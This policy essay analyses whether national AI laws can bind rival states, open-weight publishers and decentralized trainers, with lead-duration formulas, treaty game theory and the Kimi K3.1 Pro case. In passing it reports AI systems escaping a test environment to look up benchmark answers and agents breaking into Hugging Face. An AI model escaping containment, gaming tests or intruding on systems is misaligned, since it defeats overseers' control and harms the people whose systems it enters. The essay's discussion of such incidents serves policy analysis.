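The EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power and few developers near the frontier, so it can set conditions for selling a model but can't slow the companies that build them. Its testing rules can still spread beyond Europe, because a developer that has tested a model for European customers gains little by selling an untested version elsewhere. California has more influence than its size suggests because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. They would probably accept demanding minimum safety standards to stay. A limit on the pace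 of AI development would give them a strong reason to follow Musk to Texas. If the law still applied to them through their Californian customers, they would also have a strong reason to delay releases in California alone.

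## What if rival states stay outside the law?

A US law could reach about four-fifths of the world's recent AI computing power, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Opponents of regulation think this defeats the case for a law. They argue that if American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the Chinese developers will overtake them, and the world will get the same dangerous systems from a one-party state that could use them for surveillance and war.

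The objection also applies the collective-action argument to governments. No authority can bind both the United States and China, so if competition breaks promises between companies, it should break promises between governments too. A national law would then only turn a race between companies into a race between states.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against this view and quotes several people who hold it. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI warned the same year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year freeze on state AI laws said the country would lose the race without it. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defense against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks,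 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even Amodei accepts part of the objection, and it is one of his reasons for rejecting a complete pause.

### How long a lead lasts

What a country loses by slowing down alone depends on the size of its lead. Suppose Chinese developers, at full speed, would need L months to reach the level American developers have reached today. If the Americans slow to a fraction s of full speed, they make s months' worth of progress each month while the Chinese make one. The gap shrinks by 1 − s months each month, so the lead lasts L/(1 − s) months. At half speed, an 8-month lead lasts 16 months.

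Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

| Lead today | Lasts at 80% speed | Lasts at half speed | Lasts if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 35 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 40 months | 16 months | 8 months |
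| 14 months | 70 months | 28 months | 14 months |

A lead of L months gives developers L extra months for safety work, however the law spreads them out. With an 8-month lead, developers at half speed take 16 months to make 8 months' worth of progress, so they gain 8 months. At 80% speed they take 40 months to make 32 months' worth and again gain 8. If every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model, the delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

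Epoch's figures cover only released models, and American developers have held stronger ones back, so the true lead may be longer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is less reassuring, reporting that the gap in performance scores fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But that comparison ended in early 2025, and a gap in scores can't be converted into a lead in months.

### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that the rival moves at full speed whatever the leader does. But Chinese developers make some of their progress by reading American developers' papers and training on American models' outputs. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) also describes a White House memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that accuses Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

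If American developers slow down, rivals that copy them slow down too. Suppose half of Chinese progress comes from copying, and that half falls in proportion to American progress. If the Americans go at half speed, the Chinese go at three-quarters speed. The gap then shrinks by a quarter of a month each month, so an 8-month lead lasts 32 months, instead of the 16 it would last if the Chinese stayed at full speed. But a thief who steals a finished model's weights can close the gap in a day, so the slower pace would be wasted unless developers also protected their weights.

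Chip limits lower China's top speed in AI development. If China can reach only a fraction r of full American speed, and the United States slows to a fraction s of its full speed, an American lead of L months lasts L/(r − s) months. At r = 0.7 and s = 0.5, an 8-month lead lasts 40 months. If the United States never goes slower than China, the lead never runs out.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best chip that Chinese companies may now buy, under license, is Nvidia's second-tier H200, but they could still rent better ones over the internet from data centers in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect three days later. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Business Standard's *Trump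 warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes the step as limiting what several countries may provide to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told reporters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centers entirely. If that halved Moonshot's progress, its r would fall to about 0.5, and American developers could halve their pace without losing any of their lead over it.

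The record so far suggests a smaller effect. China has received only about a tenth of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, yet its best models have stayed within fourteen months of the American ones. Controls also push Chinese companies to make their own chips. Bessent said they had ordered few H200s because they were building up their own supply, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

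A third complication favors the objection. The formula treats a month of progress as a fixed amount, but developers will make far more progress in a month once AI models build their own successors. Suppose American developers are four generations ahead. Their lead is 120 days if a generation takes 30 days to build, but only 20 days if it takes five. Now suppose a law makes them wait 90 days before using each new model for research, and a Chinese rival can also build a generation in five days. The Americans then complete a generation every 95 days and the rival every five, so the rival catches up in about three weeks.

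The objection is weakest against a law that slows development now and strongest against a limit on self-improving AI, which supporters of pacing consider the most urgent measure. Congress could let the president suspend the limit if a rival developed self-improving AI. This would require good intelligence about Chinese laboratories, and a president who disliked the limit would be tempted to find a Chinese breakthrough in weak evidence.

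### Why a state might slow down anyway

The simplest reply is that a lead doesn't improve safety unless the leading country uses it to do so. A country seven months ahead can spend some of those months making its models controllable and still be first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues instead that leads in AI disappear too quickly to be worth sacrificing safety for. These replies don't fit together well. If leads disappear within months whatever anyone does, a country gains little from deregulation, but it also has little time to use for safety work before rivals catch up.

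A government also has reason to fear its own AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a country that rushes to build superhuman AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins everyone, and that a careful one has a 5% chance. China rushes whatever the United States does. The United States has a 90% chance of building it first if it also rushes and a 60% chance if it is careful. An American success is worth 10, a catastrophe 0 and a Chinese success v, which each American government would set for itself.

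- Rushing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.8 × v, or 7.2 + 0.08v.
- Care is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × v, or 5.7 + 0.32v.

Care is the better choice when v is above 6.25, so only a government that could tolerate a Chinese success would choose to be careful. But if the United States had a longer lead and still had a 75% chance of being first with a careful approach, v would only have to exceed about 0.6. Even a government that considered a Chinese victory almost as bad as a catastrophe would then do better to be careful.

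The result depends on how much care reduces the danger. If care cut the chance of catastrophe only from 20% to 15%, v would have to exceed 6.9 even with the longer lead. Someone who doubts that extra time makes AI safer should therefore find the objection much more convincing than someone who trusts the safety research.

A race between two states might also be safer than the current one. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a race between two teams is usually less dangerous than a race among five, and a national pace limit would make a country's developers act more like one team. But states can be more hostile to each other than companies are, and they have more ways to harm each other.

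### China's binding rules

China already regulates its developers while they compete with American ones. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. Under a supporting technical standard, companies should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

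This is closer to a license for releasing models than anything in American federal law, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while subject to it. A government in a race can evidently impose binding rules on its own companies when it fears what their products might do.

But the Chinese government most fears political speech it doesn't control, and its rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese developer could use an unreleased model to build its successor without asking permission. China has some minimum safety requirements but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

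The Chinese government has also called for international rules. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later Xi Jinping called for a global system of AI governance. These calls are weak evidence that China would accept a limit on itself. Like a trailing company, a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, and it can ask for them whether or not it intends to obey them. Amodei's plan combines safety talks with continued export controls, and Chinese critics called it a Cold War tactic. Their reaction is a better guide than these calls to the terms China would refuse.

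### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became a larger subject at each meeting. Before the September summit in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). During the visit, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

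The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had already announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Both governments then confirmed that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Their statements, which appear side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Economic officials had previously discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

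An incident line would have been useful last summer. If an American company's escaped agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the line doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations more durable.

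Bessent hoped to go further at the November meeting in Shenzhen by having the two countries exchange their standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump told NBC that he and Xi also favored "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

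*Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that the United States would resist measures that stifled it. The objection assumes that China would stay outside any binding agreement. Nobody has tested this, because the United States has not offered one, and in public Trump is more hostile to international rules than Xi. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

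### When outsiders join a treaty

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires every state to regulate the threat AI poses to human survival. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a failure to prevent serious and irreversible harm. Even if they are right, the International Court of Justice can hear a case only against a state that accepts its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general.

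A treaty on AI would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett showed in the 1990s why such treaties tend to stay small. Suppose there are 20 countries, and a country that cuts its pollution pays 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that cuts alone loses 7. Three countries that cut together get 9 each and pay 10, so they still lose. Four get 12 each and pay 10, so each gains 2. None of the four will leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and it would lose that gain. But a fifth country gets 12 by staying out and only 15 − 10 = 5 by joining. The treaty stops at four members, although each country would gain 50 if all 20 joined.

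The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, avoided this problem, and every country has now joined. One reason was that the United States, the largest polluter, stood to gain from making cuts whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American cuts alone would bring Americans benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion.

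Barrett emphasizes another reason, the ban on trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Suppose the example includes such a ban, and trade with each partner is worth 1. A country that joins still loses 7 on its pollution cuts, but it also gains trade with members and loses trade with outsiders. If 10 others have joined, it gains 10 trading partners and loses 9, a net gain of only 1, so it stays out. If 14 have joined, it gains 14 and loses 5, and the net gain of 9 outweighs the 7. Once more than 13 others have joined, every country wants to be in. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the protocol made joining less risky by not taking effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. In 1990 members also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

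An AI treaty would need relatively few members to work, since most of the relevant computing power is in two countries. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold from outsiders. The United States could limit access to countries that adopt equivalent safety rules, which would give countries such as the United Arab Emirates and India a strong reason to join.

The same approach doesn't currently work on China, because the United States withholds its best chips whatever China does. A trade ban gives a country a reason to join only if the ban ends when it joins. To use chips as an inducement, an American president would have to be willing to sell China better ones once it accepted limits, giving up some of the lead that the controls protect. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the chip controls. That could work if a longer lead makes the Chinese government more eager to talk,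 but it omits the inducement that brought outsiders into the Montreal Protocol. Waiting also weakens the offer, since each improvement in Chinese chips makes American ones less valuable to China.

### Why a domestic law helps abroad

Opponents argue that a national law is a concession that China would accept without giving anything in return. Supporters reply that without such a law, the United States has nothing credible to offer. A president could promise Xi that American developers would slow down, but could not force them to, and the next president could drop the promise. A statute enforced through inspections and fines is much harder to reverse, and Chinese officials can read its terms.

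The history of environmental treaties supports this reply. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and then led the negotiations. On climate change, by contrast, it signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 without a domestic law to back it. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

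Congress could also make the law depend on what rivals do. For example, the statute could set a mild pace limit that tightened automatically once China adopted a comparable one, or that lapsed if the American lead fell below three months. Developers that started with a seven-month lead and worked at half speed would reach that threshold after eight months. Such a clause limits how much the country can lose by going first. But the federal government would have to measure the lead, and developers that dislike the limit would have an incentive to say the lead was shrinking.

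### Checking what the other side does

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. They eliminated 2,692, and each side sent inspectors to watch the other do it. So bitter rivals can verify a sensitive agreement. Limits on AI would probably be harder to verify, because a copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives, while the treaty's inspectors had large objects to count.

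Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both the United States and China. They write that China can't accept outsiders examining its confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate that industry at home. Outside inspection would also be a problem for American laboratories, because an evaluator from a rival state would be hard to tell from a spy.

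Some promises can be verified with less access than others. Satellites can spot large data centers, and inspectors could count the chips inside and measure the electricity without seeing any model weights. Those checks would help verify a cap on total computing power. But inspectors would need a developer's logs to learn whether it was using its newest model to build the next one. The Shenzhen promise about military decisions is even harder to check, since an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or just approved it.

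A lead partly makes up for poor inspection. If both countries agree to develop AI at half speed and China secretly races for a year, it gains six months. With a 7-month lead, the United States would still be ahead when it found out. China needs to detect cheating sooner than the United States does, because a year of cheating by American developers would put them 13 months ahead instead of seven. China also has better sources of information, because American companies face journalists, whistleblowers and, under a strong domestic law, government inspectors.

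Mistaken accusations are another danger, since there is no court to settle them. Suppose each quarterly inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting a violation, and the accused country's rival withdraws whenever that happens. Even if both sides complied fully, the agreement would have only about a 66% chance of lasting two years. Negotiators could improve those odds by requiring a second inspection before either side withdrew, and the new incident line would be a natural place to raise suspicions first.

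Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to act only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. Wilkinson and colleagues advise drafting treaties and agreeing on "red lines" in advance, so that governments don't have to improvise in a crisis. A severe enough AI disaster would leave nobody able to use the drafts. But smaller shocks can also lead governments to act. The United States and China agreed on their incident line two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

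## Can the law reach open-weight publishers and decentralized trainers?

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. An American law that kept every American model behind safeguards would leave those copies in circulation. A few small projects also train models on scattered computers connected over the internet, with no large data center for an inspector to visit. Both groups cast doubt on the argument's sixth premise, that a rule can reach enough of the developers that matter. They need separate treatment because an open-weight publisher is usually a company with an address and a strong model, while a decentralized project may have no address and so far has only weak models.

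### Why the law has to act before release

Users reach a closed model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a complete copy that nobody can recall, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could correct that behavior in its next model, but not in the copies people already had.

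The publisher also gives up most of its safeguards. A closed developer can screen requests and ban customers, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without screening and retrain it to stop refusing. A regulator therefore has to test an open-weight model as its least scrupulous user would run it.

Pre-release testing also has to be more reliable for open models than for closed ones, because a regulator can't withdraw open models after release. Suppose testers miss one dangerous model in ten, and experience after release exposes half of those in time to prevent harm. If the regulator withdraws the exposed closed models, 5% of dangerous closed models stay in use, compared with 10% of dangerous open models. To make open models as safe as closed ones, testers would have to miss only one dangerous open model in twenty.

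### Who can still be regulated after release

Once the weights are public, a government can still regulate the sites that distribute them and the companies that run them. Here is what a US law could do at each point:

| Point of control | American publisher | Chinese publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Require tests or a delay before release, or forbid it | Threaten its access to American customers and chips |
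| Hosting site | Order an American site to remove the files | The same, but Chinese sites can keep them up |
| Cloud provider | Stop American clouds from serving the model, or make them screen requests | The same, but foreign clouds can still serve it |
| Business user | Restrict its use in banks, hospitals or government contracts | The same |

Cloud providers matter because the strongest open models are too big for most people to run themselves. Moonshot's current model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes and fill 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $25,000 a chip, the chips alone cost $450,000, so most users rent access from a company that has the hardware.

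The companies that host open models are few and large. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks, an American host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for software developers did at the end of March. A law could make hosts check who their customers are and screen for cyberattacks, as closed developers do. Moonshot, which publishes Kimi K3, already relies on being able to enforce terms against hosts. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that the model's license puts commercial obligations on large companies that sell access to it.

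Rules for those who host open-weight models work best on people who would mostly have complied anyway. A bank won't run a forbidden model, but a criminal gang can rent chips abroad, and an intelligence service can buy its own. Smaller open models also run on much cheaper hardware. Rules for hosts would make casual misuse harder but wouldn't keep a strong model from a determined attacker, so they can't replace testing before release.

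### What the EU requires of open models

The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies that build on their models. It must still meet the Act's duties on copyright and training data.

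The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The publisher then has the same duties as a closed developer. A publisher outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. With about 104 billion parameters active at a time, Kimi would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a much smaller open model with 18 trillion tokens of training data. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take about 160 trillion tokens, so SB 53 probably doesn't cover Kimi.

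The European rules have two gaps for open-weight models. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall doesn't remove copies on other people's computers. And under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes far less.

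### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

The model became much better at hacking as a side effect. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the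 attacker's choosing. Moonshot reported these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but this reversed fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the new training had added to its score. A hacker could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. Open-weight publishers therefore face a collective-action problem of their own, since one company's restraint achieves little while another publishes a better hacking tool.

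Moonshot decides how much to remove by the rule that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier considers the argument serious but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison, because it depends on Moonshot's own test. The rule also lets hacking ability rise as fast in open models as in closed ones. This could help supporters of pacing, because if a law slowed American developers and Moonshot kept to its rule, hacking ability in Moonshot's models would have to rise more slowly too. However, the rule is voluntary and covers only hacking.

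Governments had a chance to test the model before the weights came out, because Moonshot waited 12 days between the two releases. They had used a similar gap in July. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, with its weights due by July 27. On July 23 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the American testing body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that K3 was significantly weaker than the best closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot released the weights as planned.

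If US law had required approval before release, such a test would have had consequences. Congress could have made approval a condition for selling access to Americans, and barred Hugging Face, the American site where Moonshot published the weights, from carrying an unapproved model. Moonshot would have lost customers, which might have persuaded it to wait or to remove more. If it had refused, it could have published the files on a Chinese site. Huawei has announced that its chips can run K3.1 Pro, so Chinese cloud companies could have served it without American hardware. The law would then have kept the model from American companies but not from hackers.

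Under EU law, the Commission could have required Moonshot to show regulators its hacking test, which would have answered Maier's complaint, and could have fined the company for inadequate precautions. But of the governments involved, only China's could have stopped the upload. Open weights are therefore an obvious subject for the talks on AI risk that the United States and China have agreed to hold.

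### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open-weight and closed models by comparing the date a model's weights became public with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests.

| Open model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
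| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Open models' lag behind closed ones has no clear trend, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. On December 3 the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give slightly longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in September, put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete, and cited an average of about four months from Epoch AI. Three to four months is a fair current estimate, but it excludes closed models that developers haven't released.

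A single index can understate the gaps between models. On a public test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the most capable closed models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference.

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get good answers in the first place. At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000. If the developer spreads the questions over 1,000 accounts, each account sends only 1,000, which can look like ordinary use by a programmer.

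A distilled model learns only the skills shown in the original model's outputs. Closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a model distilled from them could become good at programming without becoming good at hacking. This protection may not last long, though, because K3.1 Pro's hacking score rose sharply through Moonshot's own training. Moonshot's test differs from the public one, so the scores aren't comparable, but the improvement on Moonshot's test was too large to dismiss.

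A law that slowed closed developers would slow open ones only to the extent that they rely on distillation, or training on the outputs of closed models. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. They probably won't, because a developer that learns by copying improves quickly only until it has little left to copy. If open models did overtake closed ones, that would be strong evidence that their developers no longer needed to learn from closed models.

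### Training a model over the internet

A company can also divide a training run between its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a run spread over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart, that together draw 10 gigawatts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community projects that train over the ordinary internet. A law that counts computing power per model rather than per building can easily reach the company, but community projects are harder to regulate.

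In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some text and compute a small correction for every parameter. They average their corrections after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

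Low-communication methods have the computers exchange data less often and send less each time. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. This cuts traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

Covenant AI combined this idea with heavy compression to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each site trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits, instead of the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 changes in full. Each site saved the changes it hadn't sent and added them to later rounds. The compression reduced each upload from about 290 gigabytes to 2. Together with the 30-step interval, it cut the traffic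 about 4,400-fold.

Pluralis, another company, splits the model itself, so that each computer holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. This lets computers with little memory take part. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model this way in 40 days. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a 107-billion-parameter model, larger than Covenant's, over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is far slower than the links inside a data center but faster than most home connections.

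| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 3 × 10^22 | Anyone, including home users |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight data-center chips |
| Grok 4 (2025), for comparison | Not published | About 5 × 10^26 | One company, xAI |

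Covenant-72B was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for Grok 4. It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, so it was almost three years behind. But the compute comparison with Grok 4 overstates how far it was from the frontier, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. That figure is about 200 times what Covenant-72B used, and the EU's threshold is about 21 times.

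Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At that rate, a decentralized run would reach the EU's compute threshold around March 2027 and California's around the end of that year. Epoch AI still doesn't expect decentralized projects to catch up with the frontier this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could at its peak have completed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27, but Bitcoin pays its participants, while Folding@home relies on volunteers.

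Decentralized training also wastes computing power, because copies of the model that train separately drift apart. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces model quality as much as losing a third of the compute. If the trend holds, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data center to produce an equally good model.

### What would reveal a decentralized run?

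A public project is easy to find because it has to recruit strangers. Covenant AI coordinated its training run through a public blockchain, and a regulator could have joined and watched. Participants stored their contributions where all the others could download them, and software called a validator scored the contributions and chose which to use.

Decentralized training makes it hard to decide who is responsible. Covenant AI chose the data, designed the model and published the result, so a law could treat it as the developer even though other people owned the chips. It also depended on a storage service from Cloudflare, an American company that a US court could order to stop providing it. A future project might have no such organizer. *Agora* describes a system in which no single entity owns or runs the cluster, though a small set of operators' computers helped with the Pluralis run. A law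 could make everyone who knowingly contributes chips to a forbidden run liable, but finding hundreds of contributors in many countries would take far more work than inspecting one company.

A developer that wanted to hide a training run would use only its own hardware. Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) indicate that a well-funded developer could exceed today's compute thresholds with clusters too small for any proposed register to cover. The cost estimates are uncertain because the simulations extrapolate from small experiments to runs many times larger. Rahman thinks the extra expense makes such a run unattractive now, but that a developer might accept it under stricter rules. A pace limit would therefore give developers a stronger incentive to hide runs than a safety floor would.

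Satellites and electricity records reveal large data centers but not small clusters. Rahman considers a register of chips the most useful substitute. Training scattered across small clusters is inefficient, so it needs more chips than a normal run, and that many missing chips would be harder to explain. Chips could also report their location. One proposal times the signals between a chip and servers at known places, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. Surprise inspections, investigations of large payments and employees who report violations would add to the chance of detection, and a long run gives all of them more time to work. Rahman concludes that these measures together would make hidden training detectable again.

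### Is it enough to regulate the frontier?

Supporters of a law can reply that it need only bind the leading developers, since others reach the same capabilities later. This is a good reply for decentralized projects today, because a model three years behind is unlikely to introduce a new danger. For open-weight models, which are about three months behind, whether the reply holds depends on how people use the delay.

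The delay before open models match closed ones can give defenders time to fix security flaws. Suppose a closed developer finds that its new model can break into a common kind of server, and warns the companies that run those servers. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, about 12% are still vulnerable when an open model with the same ability arrives 93 days later. If repairing half takes 180 days, about 70% are still vulnerable. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer than three months to develop and distribute. The delay also helps only if the closed developer looks for the danger and tells somebody, which is a reason to require frontier developers to test their models and disclose dangers.

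Limiting how fast the leading developers move would shrink their lead. Suppose Moonshot continued at full speed without copying anyone. A three-month American lead would then last three months if American developers stopped, and six if they worked at half speed. After that, Moonshot might reach a new danger first, with no closed developer ahead to give warning.

A model that can bring down a power grid stays just as dangerous after better models are released, but a law that covers only the most advanced models at any given time would stop covering it within months. The law should instead cover every model that reaches a fixed level of capability, including open-weight models that reach it after the leading models do.

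### What restrictions on open models would cost

Open models let outsiders check what a company says. In October, Maier could only report Moonshot's scores, but since November anyone with the hardware has been able to test the model. Researchers can also examine its internal workings, which closed developers rarely allow. David Siegel, who chairs Open Athena, wants to open up the data, code and experiments too, because "the frontier of AI shouldn't be built inside a black box". Few publishers do this. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe that the open-source definition asks for. Published weights let people study how a model behaves but are much less useful for finding out why.

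Open-weight models also have the benefit of increasing competition. Mozilla reported in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. This competition could slow the race or speed it up. If rivals soon offer nearly the same model cheaply, being first is worth less, which weakens the incentive to race. But a closed developer that can charge high prices only while it is ahead has to release new models more often.

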